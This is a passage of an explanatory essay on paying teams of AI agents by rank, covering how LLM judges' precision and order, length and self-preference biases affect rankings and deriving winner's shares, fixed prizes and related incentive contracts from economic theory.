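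Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence for the same reason. In *MindTailor* (2026), when two AI judges both picked a winner, they chose the same one 82% to 91% of the time. The paper cites about 81% for people on a different set of comparisons. The AI judges may be more accurate than people, or they may make the same mistakes as each other.

Another shared error comes from the work itself, because an agent that puts in more effort can still be unlucky and produce the worse report. Suppose an agent that puts in twice as much effort as another produces the better report 75% of the time, and a judge recognises the better report 70% of the time. The harder-working agent wins 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of comparisons, as before. A majority of five independent judges recognises the better report 84% of the time, but the harder-working agent still wins only 67% of comparisons, and would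 win only 75% even if the judges were perfect. Ranking the agents over five separate tasks avoids this limit, because an agent that is unlucky on one task may not be unlucky on the next.

### Random error and systematic bias

Random error lowers r but favours nobody. Bias gives an advantage to something other than effort. Adding two terms to the formula separates them:

ln(odds that agent 1 wins) = r ln(e1/e2) + b(z1 − z2) ± c

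Here z is an irrelevant feature of the work, such as its length, and b is how strongly the judge responds to it. The last term is the effect of order, with a plus sign when agent 1's work comes first and a minus sign when it comes second. *DIAL* (2026) discusses Bradley-Terry models that include order in this way.

The principal can turn the order effect into random error by shuffling the reports. Suppose a judge has r = 2 and also multiplies the odds of whichever report comes first by 4. If agent 1's report always came first, agent 1 would win 80% of the time at equal effort. If one agent puts in twice the effort of the other, its report wins 94% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. With random order it wins 72% of the time, which corresponds to an r of 1.37. This is the r to use in the contract, because it describes the ranking the agents will face.

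Order effects vary too much between tasks for the principal to reuse a correction estimated on other tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 tasks. But *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found that it chose the second one in 273 of the 329 cases where order affected the verdict, and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second in 794 of 908 such cases and the first in one. Better judges are less sensitive to order, but it still affects their verdicts. In the test by Yang, Hou and Yang, swapping the order changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models.

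Shuffling does not remove a judge's bias toward length or style, because these are features of the work itself. When Yang, Hou and Yang added harmless padding to answers, they measured a bias of 54.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model and roughly 13% for MiniMax. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that had lost a comparison to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open-weight judges then reversed about 35% of their verdicts.

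A judge may also favour text from its own model. On one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) found that judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. These figures are hard to interpret because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges scored single answers against a checklist, especially on coding tasks where the judge recognised its own work. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that none of the agents use.

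More votes can make bias worse. If a padded report beats an equally good one 60% of the time in a single judgment, it wins 68% of the time with a majority of five independent judgments, because the extra votes reduce random error but not the judge's preference for length. Qian and colleagues warn that their method, which gives consistent judges more weight, may also favour longer answers in the final ranking if most of the judges consistently do.

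The principal can measure b in much the same way as r. It holds effort fixed, pads one copy of each report, and counts how often the padded copy beats the original. If the rate is reliably above 50%, an agent can gain by padding, whether or not it intends to.

### When to compare and when to score

A judge can rank pieces of work by comparing them directly or by scoring each one separately and putting the higher score first. Comparison has its clearest advantage when scores tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers both ways. Scores out of 100 tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while comparisons tied on 3.9%. Choosing by score achieved 21.1% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have made over random choice, and choosing by comparison achieved 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones that raised the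 overall results. In a stricter test with four answers to each prompt that also accounted for the tokens used, comparison did worse than scoring.

Two other studies favour comparison over separate scoring. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, found that comparing two answers side by side predicted people's preferences up to 18 percentage points better than scoring them separately. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two models judge descriptions of a simulated lander's flight. The stronger model was more accurate than the weaker one at comparing descriptions but less accurate at scoring them, because it gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that half of the relevant pairs tied.

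Scoring works better than comparison when the answers differ mainly in style. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, the rewrites reversed 35% of comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by scores. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. When they did pick a winner, they tended to choose the more assertive or wordier answer, whereas random choices would have done no harm.

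*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), by contrast, found no significant difference overall between the two methods, although scoring was clearly better for one model on one criterion. Many of the models gave every reply the same score, so their scores could not be used to rank the replies. Scoring can also have an order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour certain positions in the list of possible scores.

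Ranking-based pay makes it harder to choose between scoring contributions and comparing them. If the contract works, both agents put in the same effort and their contributions are close in quality. Such contributions are likely to tie on scores, and comparisons between them are the least accurate. In Landesberg's test, comparisons were right on 94.1% of pairs with a large difference in quality but only 66.3% of pairs with a small one.

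The principal can choose between comparison and scoring by running both calibrations with each method, tossing a coin when scores tie. Suppose that under comparison, work done with double the effort wins 80% of the time and a padded copy wins 60%, while under scoring the rates are 65% and 51%. Comparison is more precise, with an r of 2 instead of 0.9. But doubling effort changes the log-odds of winning about 3.4 times as much as padding does under comparison, and about 15 times as much under scoring. Scoring is the better basis for pay here, because a larger winner's share can make up for low precision but would increase the reward for padding.

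## Setting the winner's share so that effort is efficient

After choosing a judge and measuring its precision r, the principal still has to set the winner's share s, the fraction of the output that goes to the agent ranked first. In a team of two, the loser gets the remaining 1 − s, so the division is balanced, meaning that the payments always add up to the output. Gershkov and colleagues proved in 2009 that some value of s makes efficient effort an equilibrium for a wide range of output and cost functions. Holmström's theorem rules this out for any balanced division based on output alone.

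### The agent's choice

Take the two agents from the free-riding example, who together produce a(e1 + e2) and each bear a cost of e²/2. Agent 1 comes first with probability p = e1^r / (e1^r + e2^r), so its average payoff is

u1 = a(e1 + e2)[ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)] − e1²/2

The expression in square brackets is agent 1's expected share, which equals (1 − s) + p(2s − 1). The agent always receives the loser's share, 1 − s, and with probability p it also receives the gap between the two shares, 2s − 1.

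An extra unit of effort adds a to the output, of which the agent expects to get its share. It also improves the agent's chance of winning the gap. The agent keeps adding effort until these two gains together equal the cost of the last unit:

a[(1 − s) + p(2s − 1)] + a(e1 + e2)(2s − 1)(dp/de1) = e1

Because the agents are alike, we can look for an equilibrium in which both choose the same effort e. Each then wins half the time and expects half the output, which is 2ae. Tullock's formula gives dp/de1 = r/(4e) at that point, and the condition becomes

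e = a/2 + ar(2s − 1)/2

The first term, a/2, is the effort that equal shares produce. The second is the extra effort an agent makes in order to come first, and it grows with both the gap and the precision of the ranking. Efficient effort is a, so the second term has to supply the missing a/2. That happens when r(2s − 1) = 1, or

s = (1 + r)/(2r)

In other words, the winner's share should exceed the loser's by 1/r.

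| Precision r | Win rate at double effort | Winner's share | Loser's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1 | 0 |
| 1.37 | 72% | 0.865 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Efficient effort therefore requires one large prize when the judge is poor, and the shares should become nearly equal as the judge gets better. Gershkov and colleagues point out that a partnership that looks egalitarian may simply be efficient, because its members can tell quite accurately who is working harder.

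In the example with a = 10, suppose r = 2, so the winner gets 75% and the loser 25%, and agent 2 puts in the efficient effort of 10. The table shows what each agent nets on average as agent 1 varies its effort.

| Agent 1's effort | Agent 1, equal shares | Agent 1, 75/25 by rank | Agent 2, equal shares | Agent 2, 75/25 by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 47.5 |
| 8 | 58.0 | 48.1 | 40.0 | 49.9 |
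| 10 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 12 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 60.0 | 50.1 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 36.5 | 75.0 | 51.0 |

Under equal shares, agent 1 gains by cutting its effort, which lowers agent 2's pay. Under the ranking contract, agent 1 does best with an effort of 10, and its effort barely affects agent 2's average pay. Near the efficient point it has no effect on that pay, because agent 1 receives the full value of its last unit of effort, leaving none for agent 2.

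When r = 1 and the winner takes everything, this holds at every level of effort. Agent 1's average pay is then its chance of winning, e1/(e1 + e2), times the output, a(e1 + e2). The total effort cancels, leaving ae1, the agent's own contribution. Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer showed in *Collective Production and Incentives* (2006), an early version of the theory, that the same is true in a team of any size. An agent with this contract should put in efficient effort even if it expects its partners to put in little effort. At other values of r, efficient effort is an agent's best choice only if it expects the same from the others.

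The agents could also agree on the share without a principal. In the 2009 model, one partner proposes the winner's share, s, and the team forms only if everyone accepts. Since the partners are alike, each expects half the surplus whatever s is, so the proposer does best by choosing the share that maximizes the surplus.

### What the principal has to know

The formula for s does not contain a. Doubling the value of effort doubles both what an agent loses to its partner through sharing and the pool that the agents compete for, so the same gap between the shares still balances the two. As long as output is proportional to total effort, the principal can set the shares without knowing what the work will be worth. It does not need to know the agents' costs either, provided they are the same for both.

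The principal can set the right share without knowing the efficient effort, e*, if the judge responds to the ratio of efforts, as in Tullock's formula. Other judges can also produce efficient effort, because the proof covers any ranking that treats the agents alike and responds smoothly to effort. But if the judge responds to the difference in efforts, the right share is 1/2 + 1/(8he*), where h is the increase in an agent's chance of winning from one more unit of effort when the agents' efforts are equal. The principal then has to know e*. Measuring r at an effort close to e* gives the same share, but the principal still needs at least a rough idea of e* to do this.

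An imprecise estimate of r does little damage. If the principal sets the share for a precision of r̂ and the true value is r, each agent puts in (1 + r/r̂)/2 times the efficient effort, and the team loses a fraction (r/r̂ − 1)²/4 of the attainable surplus. Suppose doubled effort won 80 of 100 calibration comparisons, so the estimate is 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.7, and at either end the loss is only about 3%. When the error is large, underestimating r is worse than overestimating it. If the principal takes r to be 2 when it is 1, the agents do too little and the team loses 6% of the surplus. If the principal takes r to be 1 when it is 2, each agent puts in one and a half times the efficient effort and the team loses 25%, as much as it would with equal shares. A principal in doubt should therefore err toward a smaller gap between the shares.

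The principal needs to know more when extra effort brings diminishing returns. Let y be the output as a function of total effort and y' the value of one more unit. The general formula is

s = 1/2 + e*y'(2e*) / (4y(2e*)f'(1))

Here f'(1) is the rate at which an agent's chance of winning rises with the ratio of its effort to its partner's, measured where the two are equal. In Tullock's formula it is r/4, and the share simplifies to

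s = (1 + η/r)/2, where η = 2e*y'(2e*)/y(2e*)

The new quantity η (eta) is the percentage by which output rises when both agents put in 1% more effort, starting from the efficient level. It is 1 when output is proportional to effort and less than 1 when returns diminish. The gap needed for efficient effort is smaller when η is smaller, because the agents compete for the whole pool, while free-riding depends only on the value of the last unit of effort, which is below the average when returns diminish.

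If output grows with the square root of total effort, for example, η is 0.5 at every level of effort. With r = 1, the winner should then get 75% of the output instead of all of it. A principal that overlooked the diminishing returns and gave the winner everything would get 31% more effort than is efficient.

If output is a square root or any other power of effort, the principal needs to know only the shape of the curve. For most other curves, it also needs to know where on the curve the efficient effort lies. Suppose the team's output approaches a ceiling, as answer quality did in Sreenivas and Larson's model of token spending. If the efficient effort brings output to 63% of the ceiling, η is 0.58 and the winner's share at r = 1 is 0.79. If it brings output to 95%, η is 0.16 and the share is 0.58. To tell which case applies, the principal has to know the value of the output and the cost of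 effort, so it can no longer set the shares without any idea of what the work is worth.

### When the ranking is too weak

When output is proportional to effort and r is below 1, the formula gives the winner a share above 1, so the loser has to pay in. For example, the judge from the previous section, who picked the harder-working agent 60% of the time when it put in twice the effort of the other, had an r of 0.585. Efficient effort would then require s to be about 1.35. With a = 10 and an output of 200, the winner would receive 271 and the loser would pay in 71.

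Limited liability rules this out. The principal does best by giving the winner everything, which makes each agent's effort (1 + r)/2 of the efficient level. Gershkov and colleagues state the threshold for efficient effort as f'(1) ≥ 1/4, which for Tullock's formula means r ≥ 1.

Falling short of the threshold reduces surplus proportionally less than it reduces effort. The share of attainable surplus lost is (1 − r)²/4, so the 60% judge yields 79% of the efficient effort but 96% of the attainable surplus, compared with 75% of the surplus under equal shares. Even a judge who favours double effort only 54% of the time (r = 0.25) brings the surplus to 86%. This is because the last increases in effort before the efficient level add barely more to output than they cost, while the first add far more.

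Diminishing returns also lower the threshold, from r ≥ 1 to r ≥ η. With square-root output, the 60% judge is precise enough for full efficiency if the winner's share is 93%. The condition f'(1) ≥ 1/4 is therefore sufficient but not always necessary.

If output is proportional to effort, the principal can try to raise r above 1 by collecting more votes. Five independent votes raised the 60% judge's r to 1.1, so the efficient winner's share is 95%. But when the votes were strongly correlated, as they are from some language models, r stayed near 0.6. In that case, the principal would do better to look for another judge or rank the agents over several tasks.

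Choosing agents that do the same kind of work may also help. Gershkov et al. suggest that people can rank colleagues in the same specialism more precisely than colleagues with different skills, and that this may be why professional partnerships tend to form among similar specialists. By this reasoning, two agents that each analyse part of a market are easier to reward by rank than an analyst and an editor.

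### When the ranking is too precise

A precise ranking is harmful if the principal does not narrow the gap to match. When the winner takes everything, effort is still (1 + r)/2 times the efficient level at high values of r. With r = 3 and a = 10, each agent puts in 20 instead of 10. Output rises to 400, but the agents' costs also total 400, leaving no surplus.

Narrowing the gap solves this up to a point. The derivation of s considered only small changes in effort, but an agent may also consider a large one. At r = 8, the shares are 0.5625 and 0.4375. With a = 1, if both agents put in the efficient effort of 1, each nets 0.50. If one cuts its effort to 0.44 while its partner stays at 1, it almost certainly loses, but it still receives 43.75% of an output of 1.44 and nets 0.53 after an effort cost of about 0.10. Efficient effort is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

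When the ranking is very precise, the gap between the winner's and loser's shares is so small that losing hardly matters. An agent can then give up on winning, save most of its costs, and still take nearly half the output. Gershkov and colleagues show that efficient effort remains an equilibrium for r up to 5 in this example, and calculating the payoffs puts the limit at about 5.7. In a standard contest for a fixed prize, with costs proportional to effort, the corresponding limit is 2.

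The paper also guarantees more generally that efficient effort is an equilibrium if r is at least η and at most z, where output grows as the power η of total effort and an agent's marginal cost grows as the power z of its own effort. This guarantee is very conservative. With the example's quadratic costs, z is 1, so the guarantee covers no r above 1.

In a team of two, the upper limit should seldom matter, because a judge would have to pick the agent with double the effort 98% of the time to reach r = 5.7. If a principal has such a judge, it can reduce the number of votes, which lowers r and requires a larger gap. Gershkov and colleagues mention that Chung (1996) similarly gave the winner everything and adjusted the precision until effort was efficient.

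Replacing some of the judge's verdicts with coin tosses does not help. The principal would have to widen the gap to make up for the tosses, and each agent's average pay at every level of effort would then be the same as before.

### More than two agents

In a team of n agents, the principal still only needs to know who comes first. The winner gets a share s, and the others split the rest equally, each getting (1 − s)/(n − 1). Agent i wins with probability e_i^r divided by the sum of e_j^r over all n agents.

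If everyone puts in e, each agent expects 1/n of an output of nae. An extra unit of effort raises an agent's chance of winning by r(n − 1)/(n²e), and winning is worth (ns − 1)/(n − 1) of the output more than losing. The gain from an extra unit is therefore

a/n + ar(ns − 1)/n

Setting this equal to a gives

s = (r + n − 1)/(rn)

and each other agent receives (r − 1)/(rn). The winner's share exceeds each of the others by 1/r, whatever the size of the team.

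Under limited liability, the threshold does not rise with team size either. In the 2009 paper, an agent's chance of winning must rise at a rate of at least 1/n² as the ratio of its effort to any one rival's increases. Tullock's formula gives a rate of r/n², so the condition is again r ≥ 1.

Ranking helps large teams more because they lose more surplus to free-riding. If the 60% judge ranks ten agents and the winner takes everything, each agent puts in 63% of the efficient effort and the team achieves 86% of the attainable surplus. With equal shares, the team would achieve 19% of it.

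In a larger team, however, efficient effort stops being an equilibrium at a lower ranking precision. With n = 10 and r = 3, the formula gives 0.4 to the winner and 0.067 to each of the other nine. If a = 10, efficient output is 1,000, so an agent receives 100 on average, bears a cost of 50 and nets 50. If one agent does nothing, output falls only to 900, and that agent collects 60 at no cost. The shares give the right incentive for small changes in effort, but each agent gains by doing nothing when the others work efficiently, so efficient effort is not an equilibrium.

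For n agents, Gershkov and colleagues derive the shares that a symmetric equilibrium requires but do not prove that one exists. Calculating the payoffs for quadratic costs gives the following limits.

| Agents | Winner's share at r = 2 | Each other agent's share at r = 2 | Highest r that allows efficient effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 5.7 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 60% | 10% | 2.6 |
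| 10 | 55% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 0.5% | 2.0 |

A team of ten is therefore better off with a judge whose r is 2 than with one whose r is 3. At r = 2, an idle agent collects 5% of 900, or 45, which is less than the 50 it nets by working. For large teams, the principal should aim for an r between 1 and 2, where an agent that works twice as hard as another wins 67% to 80% of their comparisons.

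A principal who cannot single out one winner can instead divide the team into a top half and a bottom half and split each half's share equally among its members. *How to share it out* (Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer, 2015) shows that this can also be efficient. In the paper's example, however, the top half of a team of n agents must receive 1/2 + (n − 1)/(2r) of the output, which is possible only if the ranking's precision, r, is at least n − 1. Ten agents would need an r of at least 9. The requirement is this high because the paper's formula amounts to picking one winner and filling the rest of the top half at random. A judge who actually sorted the agents into halves would need less precision, but naming a single winner is still simpler.

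In other teams the principal can rank only some of the members. For instance, it may be able to compare three agents that each researched a market, but not the agent that assembled their findings. *How to share it out* also gives an efficient rule for this case if at least two agents can be ranked. Each agent outside the ranking receives a part of the output that varies strongly enough to give it the full value of a small change in its effort. The ranked agents divide what remains, so the budget still balances. This rule depends on the realised output and on a, so the principal now has to know what effort is worth.

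### What the result assumes

The formulas apply to risk-neutral agents, which value a certain 100 the same as an even chance of 200 or nothing. With a = 10, r = 1 and two agents, the contract offers that gamble. An agent that dislikes risk bears a loss that the formulas leave out, and its effort may change too. Gershkov and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Nalebuff and Stiglitz in which risk aversion could push effort in a tournament either above or below the efficient level. Rasmusen acknowledged that his scheme, which gives the entire output to one agent on the basis of noisy observations, relies heavily on risk neutrality.

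A more precise ranking reduces the risk by narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's pay. In the example, an agent receives 100 plus or minus 100/r, so at r = 5 it gets either 120 or 80. Repeating the task also reduces the risk relative to expected earnings. A firm whose agent does 100 such tasks at r = 1, with independent rankings, expects to earn 10,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. *How to share it out* finds that, for risk-neutral agents, the same shares remain efficient when output includes a random error that averages zero.

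Agents also have to be alike for a single share to work, except at r = 1, where each one expects to receive its own contribution anyway. For unequal partners, Gershkov and colleagues let the winner's share depend on who wins. Suppose a = 10 and r = 2, and effort costs agent 2 twice as much as agent 1. The efficient efforts are then 10 for agent 1 and 5 for agent 2, output is 150, and agent 1 wins 80% of the time. Solving the two agents' conditions together gives these shares:

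| Winner | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.806 | 0.194 |
| Agent 2 | 0.111 | 0.889 |

Agent 2 gets more for winning than agent 1 would, and also more for losing. On average, agent 1 still receives 100 and agent 2 receives 50, which is what each contributes. Gershkov and colleagues found no bargaining procedure in which the partners would propose such shares, because the proposer gains by proposing shares that favour itself. Partners can avoid this problem by agreeing on the rule before they know which of them will have the higher costs. A principal outside the team can impose the shares, but it has to know how the agents differ.

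The ranking must respond to each agent's effort separately, so a signal about the team's total effort isn't enough. *How to share it out* gives the example of a signal that shows only whether the sum of efforts, measured with error, exceeds some level. More effort from either agent makes this signal more likely, so the principal cannot use it to reward one agent at the other's expense. The judge can also rank the agents' contributions to the output instead of their effort, and the same kind of rule works if extra effort raises an agent's chance of having made the largest contribution.

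All these results assume that the agents choose their efforts once and at the same time. For agents that work in turn, Strausz's *Moral Hazard in Sequential Teams* shows that a balanced rule without a ranking can make efficient production the only equilibrium, even if each agent has only imperfect information about its predecessors' work. A principal with a pipeline of agents should consider that rule first. If it uses the ranking contract anyway, the agent that moves first in a team of two has little to gain from influencing its partner's effort, because at the efficient point a small change in that effort does not affect the first agent's pay.

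For the same reason, the contract gives agents no incentive to help one another. The model leaves out help, since each agent's effort adds only to its own contribution. Suppose agent 1 could point out an error in agent 2's analysis, and that doing so would add as much to the output as one unit of agent 2's effort. Under equal shares, agent 1 would gain a/2 by pointing it out. Under the efficient ranking contract, it would gain nothing, because its smaller chance of winning would offset its gain from the larger output. It would therefore not report the error if doing so took any effort.

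This loss can outweigh the gain in effort. *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams* (2024) found, in a laboratory experiment with people of differing ability, that competitive incentives generally did worse than noncompetitive ones, and that a larger bonus did not bring enough extra effort to make up for the lost help. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of five decades of theory, concludes that the choice between collective pay and relative evaluation depends on the organisation. The winner's share derived here suits agents that work on separate parts of a task. If much of the value comes from agents correcting and building on each other's work, the principal should set the winner's share lower than the formula gives, or pay for help separately.

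## Choosing what to divide: the output, a fixed pool or a prize won from other teams

The output-sharing contract pays the agents out of what they produce together. A principal whose task brings in no money must fund the prizes itself, which changes the formula for the right prizes. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) developed the theory of these fixed-prize tournaments partly to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. Lazear and Rosen see the president's salary as a prize that makes everyone in more junior positions work harder.

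### The efficient gap between fixed prizes

Suppose the agent ranked first receives W1 and the other W2, whatever the team produces. In the running example, agent 1's average payoff is

u1 = W2 + p(W1 − W2) − e1²/2

where p is its chance of coming first. The agent no longer gets a share of the extra output, so its only reason to work harder is to win the gap between the prizes. When both agents put in e, one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by r/(4e), and each agent stops where (W1 − W2)r/(4e) = e. Efficient effort is a, which requires

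W1 − W2 = 4a²/r

With a = 10 and r = 2, the gap is 200. If the prizes must also add up to the efficient output of 200, the winner gets all of it. At the same precision, the output-sharing contract pays 150 and 50, a gap of 100. Output sharing always halves the gap, because the agent's share of any extra output already supplies half of the incentive. A principal that sets aside a fixed pool of 200 and divides it 75/25 therefore gets an effort of 7.1 from each agent instead of 10.

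In Lazear and Rosen's model, the winner is the worker with the higher output, which is effort plus luck. The efficient gap between prizes is V/g(0), where V is the value of a unit of output and g(0) measures how often luck leaves two equally hard-working people almost level. The more luck varies, the rarer close finishes are and the wider the gap has to be. This gap is proportional to V, whereas the gap in the running example rises with the square of a, because a judge who responds to the ratio of efforts is less sensitive to one more unit of effort when both agents are already working hard.

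### What happens when the principal misjudges the value

Both formulas include the value of effort, a, but the formula for the winner's share does not. Suppose r = 2 and the principal sets the prizes as if a = 1, so the winner gets 2 and the loser nothing. If a is actually 2, each agent still puts in an effort of 1, although 2 would be efficient. Output is 4 and the costs add up to 1, so the surplus is 3, a quarter less than the attainable 4. Dividing the output 75/25 would have achieved the full surplus.

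The opposite mistake, setting the prizes for a = 2 when a is really 1, is worse. Each agent puts in 2, so output and costs are both 4 and no surplus remains. In general, prizes set for a value of â lose a fraction (1 − â/a)² of the attainable surplus. A principal that is unsure of a should set the prizes for the average value it expects. If a is equally likely to be 1 or 2, prizes set for 1.5 lose 10% of the attainable surplus on average.

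With fixed prizes, the principal also has to know the agents' costs. If effort costs the agents twice as much as the principal assumed, they work too hard, which loses 17% of the surplus, whereas output sharing again loses nothing. But fixed prizes are no more sensitive than output sharing to mistakes about the judge. A principal that takes r to be 2 when it is 1 loses 9% with fixed prizes and 6% with output sharing. If it takes r to be 1 when it is 2, it loses 17% with fixed prizes and 25% with output sharing.

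### Paying for the prize

A wide gap is expensive when agents cannot put in money of their own. At r = 1, the running example needs a gap of 400, twice what the team produces. Lazear and Rosen avoid this problem because their workers in effect pay an entrance fee. Each worker receives the expected value of their output, plus the fee if they win or minus the fee if they lose. Limited liability rules out such fees, so a prize funded from output cannot exceed the expected output. The table compares the best prize of this kind with the best output-sharing contract.

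| Ranking precision r | Effort, fixed prize | Surplus, fixed prize | Effort, output sharing | Surplus, output sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.585 | 29% | 50% | 79% | 96% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Percentages of the efficient effort and of the attainable surplus.*

At r = 1, the fixed prize does no better than equal shares without any ranking, and at lower precision it does worse. Efficient effort also stops being an equilibrium at a lower precision under the fixed prize, at r = 4 compared with about 5.7 under output sharing.

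A principal that can share output should therefore do so. Often it can't, because the work brings in no revenue, or because it saves money but nobody can separate the savings from the rest of the company's results. Revenue that arrives years later is also little use to a firm that has to pay for computing now. In these cases, the principal has to estimate a and fund the prizes itself, which can still benefit it if the work is worth more to it than the prizes cost.

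### Why a principal might give up the right to keep the remainder

A principal that funds the prizes could reserve the right to pay less for poor work. Suppose a company promises each of two agents 150 for a good analysis and 50 for a poor one, and only the company can tell which is which. Once it has the work, it can save up to 200 by calling both analyses poor, so agents that foresee this have no reason to make an effort.

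The company can remove the temptation to disparage the work by committing to pay out 200 in any case, with 150 for the better analysis and 50 for the other, because it then saves nothing by doing so. *Rank-Order Contracts for a Principal with Many Agents* (Malcomson, 1986) shows that ranking-based pay preserves incentives even when only the principal sees the agents' performance, because the total payment never varies. However, the commitment doesn't give the company a reason to judge carefully, and it doesn't stop the company from favouring one agent if it gains by doing so, for instance because it owns that agent's operator.

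A reviewer can also be too kind. In *Delegating performance evaluation* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2020), a reviewer sees the agents' efforts perfectly but cares about the agents to a degree that the principal doesn't know. If the reviewer's report could change the total payment, a reviewer who cared a lot about the agents would raise the total, and one who cared mainly about the principal would lower it. If the report could also change the size of each prize, a kind reviewer would make the prizes equal. The best contract therefore fixes every prize in advance and lets the reviewer decide only which agent gets each prize.

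Letina and colleagues find that the best set of prizes for n agents is n − 1 equal prizes and one of zero. One agent then gets nothing even if all of them have worked well, which is a common complaint about companies that force managers to rank their staff. But a manager who could reward everyone might do so regardless of their work, which would remove the incentive. Letina and colleagues cite a similar proposal to give each foreign aid officer a fixed budget to divide among several countries, because an officer who judges one country at a time may be too lenient to withhold money.

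Output sharing tempts the principal to understate revenue instead of quality, so the agents need to see the accounts, or at least trust whoever keeps them. A fixed pool that the principal deposits with a third party doesn't have this weakness.

A principal can also keep a fixed percentage of the output for itself and still bring about efficient effort. If the agents divide a fraction β of the output, the winner's share of that fraction has to be

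s = 1/2 + (2/β − 1)/(2r)

With a = 10, r = 2 and β = 0.8, the winner gets 87.5% of the agents' part. The principal keeps 40, and each agent nets 30 on average. The principal can keep at most (r − 1)/(r + 1) of the output, which is a third at r = 2 and nothing at r = 1, so it can earn more with a more precise judge.

### The outsider who keeps what the team forfeits

Holmström's solution to free-riding gives up budget balance and lets an outsider keep the whole output if it falls short of the efficient level. The rule needs no ranking, but the outsider profits when the team fails. If output is 199, the outsider collects all of it, so it could secretly offer agent 1 a payment of 120 to cut its effort from 10 to 9.9. Agent 1 would lose the 100 it would otherwise receive but gain about 21 overall, including the effort saved. The outsider would keep 79, and agent 2 would lose 100. Rasmusen mentions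 this danger, and *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) offers it as an explanation for why organisations use supervision more often than such schemes, even though supervision costs money. By contrast, a principal that keeps a fixed percentage of the output gains when the team does well.

*Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes two other weaknesses of the rule. First, the rule works because an agent loses all its pay if output falls even slightly short of the target. If output also depends on luck, or if the agents are unsure of the target, a small cut in effort only slightly raises the chance of missing it, and free-riding returns. Second, the rule has inefficient equilibria. In the example, one agent can put in 6 and the other 14, because the harder-working agent still nets 2 and would get nothing if it did less.

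### Punishing one agent, or all but one

Rasmusen's lotteries for risk-averse agents keep the money inside the team when output falls short. The *scapegoat* contract takes away one randomly chosen agent's pay, and the *massacre* contract gives one randomly chosen agent everything. Suppose ten agents produce 990 instead of the required 1,000. The scapegoat contract gives each agent a 90% chance of 110, and the massacre contract gives each a 10% chance of 990. Both contracts pay each agent 99 on average, but the massacre is the bigger gamble, so it deters agents that the scapegoat contract would not. Rasmusen proved that if any budget-balancing contract can achieve efficiency in this setting, the massacre can.

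In a team of two, the contracts are the same, since one agent gets the whole output and the other nothing. When a = 10, they deter every cut in effort only if the agents dislike risk enough to accept about 75 for certain instead of an even chance of 200 or nothing. This figure assumes that their dislike of risk does not depend on their wealth. A small developer with one large contract might dislike risk that much. A company that runs agents on thousands of tasks probably would not, because its gains and losses average out. Larger fines also work, but only on agents with wealth to lose.

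The threat also has to be credible. Once a shortfall is discovered, all the agents would prefer to cancel the draw and share the output. Rasmusen suggests holding the draw after the agents have chosen their efforts but before anyone knows the output. At that point, only an agent that has shirked has a reason to object.

A ranking makes the scheme much less demanding. Rasmusen points out that if the team can observe individual efforts, even noisily, it can use those observations instead of chance to decide whom to punish. In the example, the agents could split the output equally if it reaches 200, and give all of it to the agent ranked first if it does not. If r is at least 1, an agent that cuts its effort to d wins with a probability of at most d/(10 + d). Output is 10(10 + d), so the agent expects at most 10d, the value of its own contribution, and cannot gain by shirking. Even risk-neutral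 agents then put in efficient effort, and each is certain to receive 100 because the shortfall never happens. There is also no upper limit on r. However, the principal must know the efficient output, and whether the team reaches it must not depend on luck.

### A fixed budget for tasks that succeed or fail

Some principals have no ranking but can tell whether each agent has succeeded at its own task, such as writing code that passes a test. *Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) studies a principal with a limited budget that it cannot use for anything else. Each agent chooses its probability of success, and a higher probability takes more effort. The paper proves that every optimal contract gives the entire budget to the agents that succeed, however few they are. A *Luce contract* does this by giving each agent a weight and dividing the budget among the successful agents in proportion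 to their weights. It can also give some agents priority over others. There is always a Luce contract that is optimal.

For example, suppose the budget is 100 and each of two agents pays 100p² for a success probability of p. The principal could use any of three rules:

| Rule | Each agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Successful agents split the 100 equally | 40% |
| Each agent gets 50 if it succeeds | 25% |
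| Each agent gets 50 only if both succeed | 0% |

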